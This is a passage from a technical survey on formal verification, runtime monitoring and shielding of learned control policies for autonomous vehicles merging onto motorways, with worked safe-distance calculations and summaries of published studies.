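This formula is true only if the car merges before it reaches the end of the lane. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (2025), a survey of decision-making methods, notes the same requirement and adds that excessive caution can reduce ramp capacity.

No policy can satisfy this formula in all traffic, because the mainline drivers could close every gap. Adding rules can make the problem worse. For example, German law also prohibits stopping on motorways, so a car with no gap has no legal action if the duties to yield, keep moving and merge before the lane ends are all taken literally. Engineers can rank the rules so that avoiding a collision comes before finishing the merge, but Mehdipour and colleagues report no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow such ranked rules.

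Goal-aware RSS, which Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, introduced, makes the promise conditional. Its rules have the form

[P] α [Q] : S

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains the notation. If the condition P holds at the start, the manoeuvre α keeps the safety condition S true throughout and ends with the goal Q achieved. Ordinary RSS covers P, α and S, and the extension adds Q.

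*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) describes how this works for a car that must cross a lane of traffic and stop on the shoulder. If the car considers only its distance from the vehicle ahead, it can get stuck in its original lane. The goal-aware method divides the journey into stages: preparing to merge between two cars, changing lanes twice, and stopping. It then works backwards through the stages so that each ends in a state from which the next can succeed.

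The same reasoning applies to an on-ramp. Suppose the car is doing 22 m/s, the mainline 30 m/s, and a lane change takes 4 s, or 120 m at mainline speed. Before changing lanes, the car should be at 30 m/s with 103 m clear in front and behind. Reaching that speed at 2 m/s² takes another 4 s and 104 m, during which the mainline cars gain 16 m on it. Condition P at the start therefore requires at least 224 m of lane remaining, a leading car at least 87 m ahead and a following car at least 119 m behind. To be able to stop at any time before the lane change begins, the car needs 263 m of lane, because stopping from 30 m/s takes 159 m including the response time.

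The calculation depends on the mainline cars holding their speed, which Kobayashi and colleagues also assume in their example. If the following car accelerates at just 1 m/s² during the first four seconds, it will be 95 m behind and travelling at 34 m/s, and the safe distance will have risen to 141 m. The merge is then no longer permissible, although P held at the start. A specification that guarantees completion must therefore state which behaviour by other drivers would void the guarantee, and what the merging car should do then.

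### What may a car assume about others?

The main standard on such assumptions is IEEE 2846, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published in April 2022. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in an ADS's safety models. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defined "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A driver who considers only reasonably foreseeable behaviour need not plan for every physically possible movement.

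The draft had no separate scenario for an on-ramp merge, but it offered simple scenarios as building blocks for more complex ones. In one of these, the ADS drives between a leading and a following vehicle, and may assume that the follower accelerates no harder than a maximum rate, brakes at no less than a minimum rate and responds within a maximum time. The RSS formula makes the same assumptions about the rear car.

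The draft gave these limits as symbols, not numbers, so developers could use the same list of assumptions and still arrive at very different safe distances, as the table above shows. The overview cites a German regulation under which an automated lane-keeping system may assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed the standard's method to extract numerical limits from driving data. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating values.

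Neither document establishes whether a merge is safe. IEEE's working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system and does not cover errors in perception and prediction. For example, a car that measures a 129 m gap with a 9 m error may have only 120 m.

### Blame or the worst case?

RSS guarantees that a car following its rules will not cause a crash, though the car may still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend this target with the example of a car boxed in on a multi-lane highway. If the surrounding drivers steer into it, no action can save it, and a rule against ever being boxed in would keep it off the road. They see RSS as a formal version of the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable precautions against harming others. They also prove that no collisions would occur if every driver obeyed the rules. *Slow Down, Move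 Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof of the rule for cars following one another. Hasuo adds that clear rules let a manufacturer know in advance which accidents it will be held responsible for.

The main objection is that a blameless car can still crash often. Suppose a policy uses the relaxed 22 m rule and merges at 22 m/s in front of a driver at 30 m/s, who takes 2 s to respond instead of the assumed 1 s. The driver closes 16 m of the gap before braking at 4 m/s², and hits the merging car with a speed difference of 4 m/s (14 km/h). The slow driver is at fault under the rule, but the merge relied on a quick response, and the policy would rely on one in every similar merge.

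RSS partly addresses this objection because it also requires a car to avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. Here the merging car could escape by accelerating if the road ahead was clear. Regulators could also require a longer assumed response time, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values. But each extra margin rules out more merges, which brings back the problem with the worst-case rule.

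Blame can also be hard to assign. Under RSS, it depends on when the distance first became unsafe and who failed to respond properly afterwards. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) point out that when information reaches each car with a delay, two cars may identify different moments, and it is no longer obvious that every accident has such a moment. In a merge, the choice of moment can determine whether the merging driver is judged to have cut in or the mainline driver to have reacted too late.

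*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the boundary between assertive and aggressive driving a social distinction, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Hasuo suggests making the rules more permissive by adapting them to local driving cultures and taking turn signals into account, since a driver who has seen a merging car's signal has different duties from one who has not. This would allow more merges but add assumptions about what the other driver has noticed.

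Some researchers now use machine learning to estimate responsibility. *CARGO* (2026) describes a cooperative merging method that uses such estimates to decide which vehicles' behaviour to correct. In dense simulated traffic, it had 56% fewer crashes than the best competing method. Its theoretical guarantees hold only if the errors in its learned models stay within limits, and the paper states that its safety margins do not establish unconditional safety.

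Blame-based rules are a more practical target for a merge, because a worst-case rule strict enough to cover every driver would keep the car on the ramp. But they are incomplete without evidence of how often their assumptions fail. Suppose the driver behind takes longer to respond than the rule assumes in one merge out of 1,000. A fleet making 500,000 merges a week would then make 500 merges a week outside the guarantee, and a proof based on the rule would not show how many of those would end in a crash.

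## What can formal proof establish about a learned policy?

A simulated test checks one sequence of events at a time, while a formal proof covers every situation that a mathematical model allows, however rare. Researchers have applied proof to learned driving policies in three main ways. They prove that a set of permitted actions stays safe for as long as the car drives, they check that a network chooses only permitted actions, and they calculate every state that a network and its vehicle could reach within a few seconds.

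The most detailed example concerns car following, not merging. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) addresses a highway-driving case study that Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk set for ABZ 2025, a formal methods conference. In the single-lane version, a neural network controls a car's speed and must never let it hit another car. The network is trained in highway-env, the simulator that Li and colleagues used for their merge policy.

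### Proving a set of actions safe for all time

Prebet and colleagues wrote their model in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Its central formula is

[α] φ

which is true if the condition φ holds after every possible run of the program α. The program can contain equations of motion as well as open choices, such as "any acceleration between these limits". A theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks each step of the proof.

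They explain the method with a toy car whose controller can set its velocity *v* instantly, at least once every *T* seconds. The car's position *p* must stay above zero. The controller may choose any velocity that satisfies

p + Tv > 0

For example, if the car is at 10 m and T is 2 s, it may reverse at any speed below 5 m/s, because it then cannot reach zero before the controller runs again. Its position is still positive at that point, so the same argument applies to every later period. The condition p > 0 is called an invariant because it holds at the start and every cycle preserves it. A short proof using the invariant can therefore cover a trip of any length.

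The proof does not specify how the controller picks a velocity, so it applies to any controller that stays within the permitted set, including a neural network. It can also keep quantities such as T symbolic. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) applies this approach to a feature that drives within one lane, so that a single proof can support many implementations. Comparing several designs also exposed dangerous edge cases caused by small changes in the decision logic.

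### The safe-braking condition

The highway model has two cars of length L in one lane. Neither reverses or exceeds a speed limit V. The network controls the rear car, and the front car may switch at any moment to any acceleration within its physical limits, including full braking at *b*_max. The rear car can always brake at *b*_min or harder, and its controller runs at least once every T seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals.

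Let the controlled car be at position *x*ₑ with speed *v*ₑ, and the front car at *x*ₒ with speed *v*ₒ. The invariant is

xₑ + vₑ²/2b_min + L < xₒ + vₒ²/2b_max

In words, if both cars braked now, the controlled car would stop before touching the one in front. An acceleration *a* that the car may hold for T seconds adds a further term to the left-hand side:

(1 + a/b_min) × (vₑT + ½aT²)

The second bracket is the distance covered before the controller runs again. Multiplying it by a/b_min gives the change in braking distance due to the car's new speed. A separate rule applies if the car would stop within T seconds.

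Rearranging the condition gives the RSS safe distance, where T is the response time. The table uses the earlier example values: both cars travel at 30 m/s, the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and T = 1 s.

| Action of the controlled car | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 103 m |
| Hold speed | 86 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 56 m |

With a gap of 90 m, the car may hold its speed or brake, but at 70 m it must brake. Below 56 m the invariant no longer holds, so the proof provides no guarantee.

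Prebet and colleagues proved that a car that starts within the invariant and takes only permitted actions will never hit the car in front. They also proved a corresponding theorem for when the controlled car is ahead, where the follower may speed up and the controlled car avoids a collision by accelerating. KeYmaera X checked all the proofs in about three minutes, and anyone can rerun them from Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *LS-Lab/Verified-Neural-Highway-Control* (2025).

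### From a proof to a checkable formula

These theorems do not show that any particular network stays within the permitted actions. A method called ModelPlex makes the connection by turning the proved model into a formula about the values before and after a single decision. For the toy car, with ⁺ marking the values after the decision, the formula is

p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0

The controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a permitted velocity and reset its clock, *t*. A computer can check this with simple arithmetic, without access to the controller's inner workings.

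The highway network outputs a score for each of three actions (braking, holding speed and accelerating), and the software takes the action with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues proved that this arrangement fits their original model, then used ModelPlex to derive the formula. Within the invariant, braking always satisfies the formula, while the other two actions satisfy it only if the gap is long enough.

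Engineers can use the formula while the car drives. A runtime monitor checks the network's choice against the formula and brakes if the choice fails. A shield of the kind that Prebet and colleagues tested first removes the actions that fail, then takes the highest-scoring action left. Engineers can also use the formula to check the network before the car drives. If the network's choice passes for every input within the invariant, the theorem applies to the network itself, and the network needs no monitor.

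### Checking a network on every input

A network verifier checks ranges of inputs, because speeds and distances vary continuously and nobody can test every value separately. Suppose a neuron outputs 2x − y, or zero if that is negative, where x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1. The output must be between 1 and 4. The verifier computes such ranges layer by layer to bound the network's final scores. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the policy meets the requirement, the verifier splits the input range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation. The amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

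*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 such tools. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it classified images, and the tools had to check only small changes to the pixels of particular pictures. A driving policy needs a guarantee over a much wider range of inputs. In the benchmark that covers a control system's whole state space, the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Another benchmark uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs.

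Lin, McPhee and Azad's merge policy has about 5,000 weights and 11 inputs. Its size alone would not rule out verification, but the search would be harder than for a policy with fewer inputs.

The safe-braking condition was a different obstacle, because it contains squared speeds. Most verifiers could not handle such formulas in 2025, so Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, a tool made for them. The 2026 competition introduced a specification language that supports nonlinear arithmetic, and one of its new benchmarks is a nonlinear adaptive cruise control problem. (Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead.)

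### Counterexamples behind a clean test

Prebet and colleagues first trained a network with two layers of 256 neurons. In slides for a June 2025 talk, they report that it had no crashes in 1,000 runs in the simulator's default traffic. By the 3/N rule, the crash rate in such traffic is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

NCubeV then searched all the inputs that the two-car model allows. In 3.6 hours it found 14,917 counterexample regions, each a set of inputs for which the network chooses an action that fails the formula. Such an action does not necessarily lead to a crash, because the car in front may not brake. But simulations started from sample points in these regions produced 538 crashes in the default traffic, all of which braking would have prevented. When the front car made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

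The network alone crashed in 996 of 1,000 new runs in which the front car braked hard and the controlled car had only its weakest guaranteed braking. With either the monitor or the shield, it crashed in none. Every run started within the invariant, so a safe action was available at the start.

Shielding the network did not change its average reward in default traffic, which stayed at 17.63, while the monitored network averaged 16.72. When the front car braked hard, both forms of protection raised the reward from 5.44 to 16.47.

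The crash-free runs are still test results, and the proof does not fully cover them. A shield of this type normally also checks that the surroundings behave as the model assumes. The simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have turned the shield off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only the invariant, and had to relax its speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside them. The monitor was also ordinary Python code, without the verified translation from proof to program available for this method.

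### A better network that still failed

In a second attempt, Prebet and colleagues started 80% of training episodes within the invariant and gave other cars a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control cycle. They also cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make it easier to verify, and assumed a fixed braking rate of 5 m/s². The new network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with the front car braking hard.

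Verification took 1.9 hours and found 11,059 counterexample regions.

| | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 2 layers of 16 neurons |
| Crashes in 1,000 runs with hard braking ahead | 996 | 0 |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from those regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from those regions, hard braking ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |

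The second search allowed up to four cars in front instead of one and used a different braking assumption, so the larger crash counts do not show that retraining made the network more dangerous. The number of regions does not measure the crash rate either, because regions can differ in size and in how often traffic enters them. Verification showed that the network was unsafe somewhere in the permitted range, but estimating how often a car would get there requires data on real traffic.

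### Why the simulator hid the failures

Prebet and colleagues trace the failures to several differences between the simulator and the written specification. In the default traffic, the intelligent driver model controls the other cars and rarely makes them brake hard, so the first network had little chance to learn how to respond. The simulator also seems to start its episodes from a small part of the permitted range, so ordinary tests missed many of the dangerous starting positions that the verifier found. The simulator always gave the controlled car full braking power, although the specification allows for weaker brakes.

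In the specification, "brake" means that the car slows down, but in the case study's original simulator settings it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is doing 10 m/s and its target is 20 m/s, braking lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car still speeds up. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting and trained new networks, because their proof would not have applied to the original ones.

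Another difference came from the simulator's time steps. In 181 runs of the retrained network in default traffic and 40 with hard braking ahead, the simulated car crashed even if it braked at once, which the proof rules out. The simulator updates cars' positions at intervals instead of continuously. In the simplest such scheme, a car keeps its old speed for a whole step before slowing down. With steps of *h* seconds, a car braking from speed *v* travels *vh*/2 too far, which is 1.5 m from 30 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds. The car in front also travels too far, but by less if it is slower, so the simulated gap shrinks too much. These false crashes disappeared with finer steps, while almost all of the crashes that the network caused remained.

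Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. This matters for merge policies because Li and colleagues, as well as Shi, Pei and colleagues, trained theirs in versions of the same simulator. The result shows that a controller can complete 1,000 runs there without crashing even though thousands of crashes can be found. It does not show that the merge policies fail in the same way, since merging produces different situations and the protective measures differ.

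When a model and a simulator disagree, either may be wrong. Prebet and colleagues trusted their model because it followed a written specification. Many projects have no such specification, so their engineers would have to find out whether the model or the simulator matches a real car.

### Reachable sets over a limited time

A third method analyzes the network and the vehicle together. It starts with a range of initial states and calculates bounds on the network's output for all of them. It then uses the vehicle's equations of motion to enclose every state that could result by the next control step, and repeats the process. Together, these enclosures contain the reachable set, which is every state the vehicle could reach within the given time. If they don't include an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period.

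In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) compare five tools on 12 problems of this kind. One problem is adaptive cruise control by a network with five layers of 20 neurons each. The car in front starts 79 to 100 m ahead at 32.0 to 32.2 m/s, then slows down in response to a command of −2 m/s². The controlled car starts at 30.0 to 30.2 m/s. For five seconds, it must keep a distance of at least 10 m plus however far it travels in 1.4 s at its current speed. All five tools proved that it does, taking between 0.07 and 27 s.

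Each calculation covers infinitely many starting states, but only within narrow limits and for one braking pattern. Covering a 10 m/s range of speeds for each vehicle in slices 0.2 m/s wide would take 2,500 calculations for two cars and 312 million for five vehicles, the number that Lin and colleagues' policy tracks. At 0.64 s each, run one after another, the 312 million would take more than six years. The tools might handle wider slices, and several computers could share the work, but every extra vehicle multiplies the number of cases.

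The networks in the competition had fewer than about 1,000 neurons, at most five hidden layers and at most 12 inputs. The vehicle's motion can make verification as difficult as the network does. For a small drone with 12 state variables, one tool finished in 30 s, another took 58 minutes, and a third was inconclusive. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking problem that had only four state variables but a speed limit that depended nonlinearly on the distance to the target. Simulations looked stable, but the calculated enclosure of the spacecraft's possible states grew until it was useless. Such a result doesn't establish whether the spacecraft would break the speed limit, because the enclosure also contains states that it can never reach.

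More frequent control steps can make this worse because each step may add error to the enclosure. A merge that takes 11.5 s, as in Li and colleagues' tests, has 115 steps at ten decisions a second, compared with 50 in the cruise-control problem.

The verdict can also depend on how the model represents the controller. Four of the tools modeled the network as updating its output at fixed intervals, and the fifth modeled it as updating continuously. For a pendulum and a rotating rigid body, the fifth tool found violations, while the others that solved the problem proved safety. Both results can be correct because they describe different systems.

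### What a merge adds

In their talk, Prebet and colleagues say that even on a road with several lanes, the core question involves two cars, either of which may be in front. Part of a merge fits this description. Their theorem allows the front car to stand still, so a parked car could represent the end of the acceleration lane. With the example values above, a car at 22 m/s could hold its speed until about 83 m of lane remained. The theorem would then guarantee that the car stops in time, but not that it merges.

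A merging car must deal with a vehicle in front and one behind at the same time, but the two theorems rely on opposite actions, braking for the vehicle in front and accelerating away from the one behind. Suppose the speed limit is 33 m/s and both the merging car and the follower can accelerate at 2 m/s². A car that merges at 22 m/s ahead of a follower at 30 m/s needs a gap of just over 28 m to accelerate to the limit without being hit, even if the follower never yields. This works only if the road ahead is clear. If the vehicle in front brakes hard, the merging car has to brake too, while the model still allows the follower to accelerate into it. A proof for the whole manoeuvre therefore has to assume that the follower responds within some time and brakes at some minimum rate, as RSS does.

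Steering complicates the proof further. During a lane change the car is partly in both lanes, so it needs safe distances to vehicles in each, and its speed affects how sharply it can steer. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, handle a simpler version of this problem, without lane changes. They verify adaptive cruise control and lane keeping separately, on the condition that each controller stays within limits the other relies on. For example, lane keeping cannot guarantee that a car stays in its lane on a curve at every speed, so it needs a limit on speed. Their method can prove or refute the safety of a controller, including a neural one, within minutes. It also checks the program that loads and runs the network.

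The collision-freedom proofs above cover only safety, so a merge policy also needs a proof that the car will finish merging before the lane ends when traffic allows it.

In *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems*, Platzer (2012) proved that a system of automated cars stays free of collisions even when any number of new cars appear on the road. Any such proof has to restrict where a new car can appear, because no controller could prevent a crash with a car that appears a metre ahead at low speed. At an on-ramp, the merge policy has to choose a place that meets this restriction.

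*Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (2020) describes earlier work that uses an abstract model of the motorway to prove that multi-lane traffic stays free of collisions during lane changes. *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL* (2018) addresses whether such controllers eventually complete the change. Goal-aware RSS covers both safety and completion, but its worked example is not an on-ramp merge.

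*eRSS-RAMP* (2024) sets out merging rules for traffic with and without cooperation between vehicles, including one that requires a vehicle to stop before the side lane ends if it has no room to merge. These rules could serve as a specification for a proof. No published proof seems to cover a learned policy that carries out a complete on-ramp merge among human drivers.

### What a proof leaves out

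A proof applies only while its assumptions hold. Suppose the controlled car follows another at 30 m/s with the minimum gap of 56 m, and its brakes achieve 3 m/s² on a wet road instead of the assumed 4 m/s². If the car in front makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², the controlled car will hit it at 15 m/s (54 km/h), even if it brakes at once.

Assumptions about traffic can also fail. When Prebet and colleagues checked their second network with several cars ahead, they assumed that each more distant car was faster than the one behind it. In traffic approaching the back of a queue, the cars farther ahead are slower, so even a network that passed this check would have no guarantee there.

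These proofs also don't cover perception errors, because they assume that the measured positions and speeds are correct. Suppose the true gap is 80 m but the sensors report 89 m, an error about as large as the average in Shi and colleagues' tests. The formula then allows the car to hold its speed, which requires a gap of 86 m. If the front car brakes fully at that moment, the controlled car will hit it at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). Engineers can subtract a maximum error from every measured gap, but the proof then holds only if the sensor error stays within that maximum. Subtracting this margin doesn't help if the sensors miss a vehicle altogether.

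Verification tools also need checking. Ladner and colleagues deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one, and they include some benchmarks solely to expose faulty verifiers. They also note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change results very close to a limit.

A policy can provably satisfy an incomplete specification and still be useless. In the highway case study, braking always satisfies the formula, so a network that only braked would pass verification on every input.

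## Can a runtime monitor make an unproved policy safe?

A runtime monitor can keep an unproved merge policy safe as long as its assumptions hold and a safe action remains available. It checks only the situation the car is in, which is far easier than proving a network safe for every input. It can also stay the same when the network changes. Krasowski notes that a proof about the network itself must be redone after every update. On an acceleration lane, however, the safe actions can run out within seconds.

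The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with dual controls, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. The switching rule is hard to design because if the monitor acts too late, the safe controller can no longer prevent a collision.

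In the traditional Simplex architecture, the safe controller keeps control permanently after a switch. This would suit a merge poorly, since one false alarm would end the attempt. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) instead lets the network take over again and retrains it on its mistakes.

### Masking, replacing and projecting

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways a shield can correct a policy. Suppose a merge policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², but the shield can verify only braking between 1 and 4 m/s².

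- Masking removes the unverified actions before the policy chooses, so it can pick only from the braking range.
- Replacement lets the policy choose, then substitutes a verified action, such as the fallback's full 4 m/s² of braking.
- Projection substitutes the verified action closest to the policy's choice, here braking at 1 m/s².

All three rely on an invariant, as the proofs of Prebet and colleagues do: the shield accepts an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and offers at least one further verified action. The shield may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one, so its model has to cover everything the real car and traffic might do.

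In tests on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone, all three methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average. Neither task involves other drivers. Replacement with a fixed fallback also has a practical advantage in traffic, because the shield needs only one safe action and doesn't have to calculate the whole safe range.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a common way to do projection. It is a quantity *h* that is positive while the car is safe and zero at the edge of danger. Udatha, Lyu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging*, define it from the distance *D* to the other car and a minimum distance *R*:

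h = D² − R²

The car must then satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. The inequality lets *h* shrink, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, so the car never crosses the boundary. If the two cars are closing at speed *c*, then dh/dt is −2Dc, and the inequality becomes a speed limit:

c ≤ α(D² − R²)/2D

With R = 8 m, the distance Udatha and colleagues use, and α = 1 per second, the cars may close at up to 19.2 m/s when they are 40 m apart, 8.4 m/s at 20 m and 1.8 m/s at 10 m. At 8 m they must not get any closer.

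This limit is useful only if the car can brake hard enough to follow it. A car closing at 19.2 m/s from 40 m would have to brake at about 10 m/s² to stay within the limit, roughly the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road. Halving α halves the permitted speed at that distance and cuts the required braking to 2.5 m/s², but makes the car drive more cautiously everywhere else. Udatha and colleagues acknowledge that a barrier condition sometimes has no solution, and that systems then resort to a hard-coded recovery manoeuvre.

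Their version allows for uncertainty in how the cars move by requiring the inequality to hold with at least a chosen probability η. For normally distributed errors and η = 99%, this adds a margin of 2.33 standard deviations. The 99% applies to each step, so if the car makes 50 decisions during a merge and the errors are independent, the inequality holds throughout in only about 61% of merges, although a violation doesn't necessarily lead to a collision.

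Udatha and colleagues also moved the condition into training, because solving a separate optimisation at each step took a lot of computation. In training, the condition limits the policy's average behaviour, but it no longer checks each action on the road. They trained one policy in CARLA, where a single mainline car aimed for 40 km/h and never reacted to the merging car. They trained another on one-on-one merges extracted from recordings of a US highway. In the CARLA example, the merging car braked fully as its distance from the mainline car approached 8 m and accelerated fully when the distance grew again. They give no collision rate. The 8 m is also less than the 26 m that the RSS formula requires at 40 km/h with the values used earlier.

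### Checking reachable sets while driving

Instead of a formula for distance, a shield can calculate where every vehicle might be over the next few seconds. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, built a shield of this kind for highway driving. The policy proposes a two-second trajectory, and the shield then works through four steps:

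1. It predicts all the positions that other vehicles could occupy if they obey traffic rules.
2. It finds states at the end of the two seconds from which the car could stay safe indefinitely, based on safe distances to the vehicles around it.
3. It calculates which collision-free areas the car can reach on the way to those states.
4. It selects the trajectory through those areas that is closest to the policy's proposal.

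If step 4 finds nothing, the car continues along the last verified trajectory. If that runs out too, an emergency planner takes over.

During training on recorded German highway traffic, the shielded policy never caused a collision or left the road. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* describes an earlier layer of this type and reports a more extreme test, in which the car executed only safe trajectories in critical urban scenes even when its planner did not account for other traffic. Both guarantees, like that of RSS, cover only accidents that the car itself would cause.

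Wang and Althoff also tested their shield with random actions in 2,816 recorded scenes. In 16.5% of them, the shield found no safe plan along the road at the start, although a real driver had been in that position. Another 11.5% ended in a collision caused by another vehicle, 47.1% timed out and 23.8% reached the goal. A trained policy would reach the goal more often, but the test shows that a shield can prevent at-fault collisions without getting the car to its goal.

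The monitor can also be too slow. The full check took 473 ms on average, while the car was supposed to replan every 400 ms. Wang and Althoff expect faster code to help. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) replaced the exact calculation with a neural network. This cut the time per step from about 10 s to 0.1 s, but it made the monitor another unproved network. By the fifth step, the network's estimate covered only about 95% of the positions that the exact method found, and the missing 5% could include the place where the two cars meet. Its safety verdicts matched those of the exact method in all 200 numerical experiments, which still leaves a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.5% on the rate of disagreement.

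### Two shields from the highway challenge

Two simpler shields also came out of the ABZ 2025 case study, for which Prebet and colleagues built their proved one. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues wrote one of them as a short set of rules in Asmeta, a toolset for modelling and checking software. One rule slows the car when the gap ahead is below the RSS distance, another speeds it up when the gap is much larger, and a third moves it to the right when that lane is free.

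In the case study, the driving policies crashed in 210 of 400 runs without the shield and in 1 of 800 runs with it. Most of the difference comes from policies deliberately trained to crash, which account for 200 of the 210 crashes. On a three-lane road, the ordinary policy crashed in 10 of 100 runs without the shield and in none of 100 runs with it.

The one remaining crash came from missing data. The simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so the automated vehicle might not detect a car in its own lane until it had overtaken a vehicle in another lane. At one decision per second, the shield then reacted too late. Doubling the decision rate prevented the crash, even though the simulator still reported only four vehicles.

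Formally checking the rules would not have revealed this. Bombarda and colleagues proved that the shield orders "slower" whenever the measured gap is too small, but not that slowing down prevents a collision. Two of their design choices would also be dangerous on a ramp. The shield counts a lane as free if no vehicle is visible ahead in it, regardless of traffic behind, and it switches off during a lane change.

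*Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that runs a model checker while the car is driving. A model checker is a program that searches a formal model for states that break a rule. Here the rule is that the time to collision with any other vehicle must never fall below two seconds. The policy ranks its actions, and the shield searches a short way ahead for violations that could follow each one. The car carries out the highest-ranked action for which the search finds no violation. Tran and colleagues report that the shield prevented collisions with little loss of efficiency.

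Looking only as far as the next check keeps the search fast, but a rule that holds now may be impossible to satisfy later. Suppose the rule requires a time to collision of at least two seconds. A car closing on a slower vehicle at speed *c* reaches that limit at a distance of 2*c*, and with braking deceleration *b* it needs a distance of *c*²/(2*b*) to match speeds. At 4 m/s² of braking, two seconds is enough only if the closing speed is at most 16 m/s. A car approaching a stationary queue at 25 m/s would still satisfy the rule 50 m away, when it needs 78 m to stop.

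### Supervised merge policies

*Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) presents a shield built for merging that supervises several automated vehicles at once. Checking every combination of their actions would take too long, so the shield ranks the vehicles and checks them one at a time. A vehicle gets higher priority if it is on the ramp, close to the end of the lane or close to the vehicle ahead.

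For each vehicle, the shield predicts the traffic several 0.2 s steps ahead. If the proposed action leads to a conflict, the shield replaces it with the action that keeps the largest minimum distance to other vehicles. It then holds that vehicle's path fixed and moves on to the next vehicle. Masking rules out only impossible actions, such as steering into a lane that doesn't exist.

In the densest traffic, with 7 to 11 vehicles and a 100 m merge lane, the collision rate depended strongly on the shield's lookahead distance. The last column gives the braking a car at 25 m/s would need to stop for a fixed obstacle, such as the end of the lane, that first came into view at that distance.

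| Look-ahead | Collision rate | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 16% | – |
| 0.6 s | 14% | 20.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | 3% | 10.4 m/s² |
| 1.4 to 1.8 s | 0% | 8.9 to 6.9 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 3% | 6.3 m/s² |
| 2.4 to 2.8 s | 5% | 5.2 to 4.5 m/s² |

A shield that predicts 0.6 s ahead would therefore detect the obstacle too late for any car to stop. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise at longer ranges to growing prediction errors. But the test was small. If it consisted of 30 episodes for each of three random seeds, zero collisions gives an upper bound of 3.3% on the collision rate, and the apparent rise could be chance.

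The shield's predictions were also unusually accurate because it modeled human drivers with the same formulas that controlled them in the simulator, apart from 5% random noise. When every action led to a conflict, the shield could only choose the one that left the most distance, which might not be enough.

Lubars, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used a conventional planner as the supervisor in *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging*. The planner uses model predictive control, which forecasts the traffic for five seconds and searches for the best collision-free speed profile. At each step, the supervisor simulates what the learned policy would do next. The planner takes over if the car would come within 0.1 m of another, or if the planner could not find a safe way to continue from where the policy would leave the car. It also takes over when its own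 plan is both smoother and faster than the policy's.

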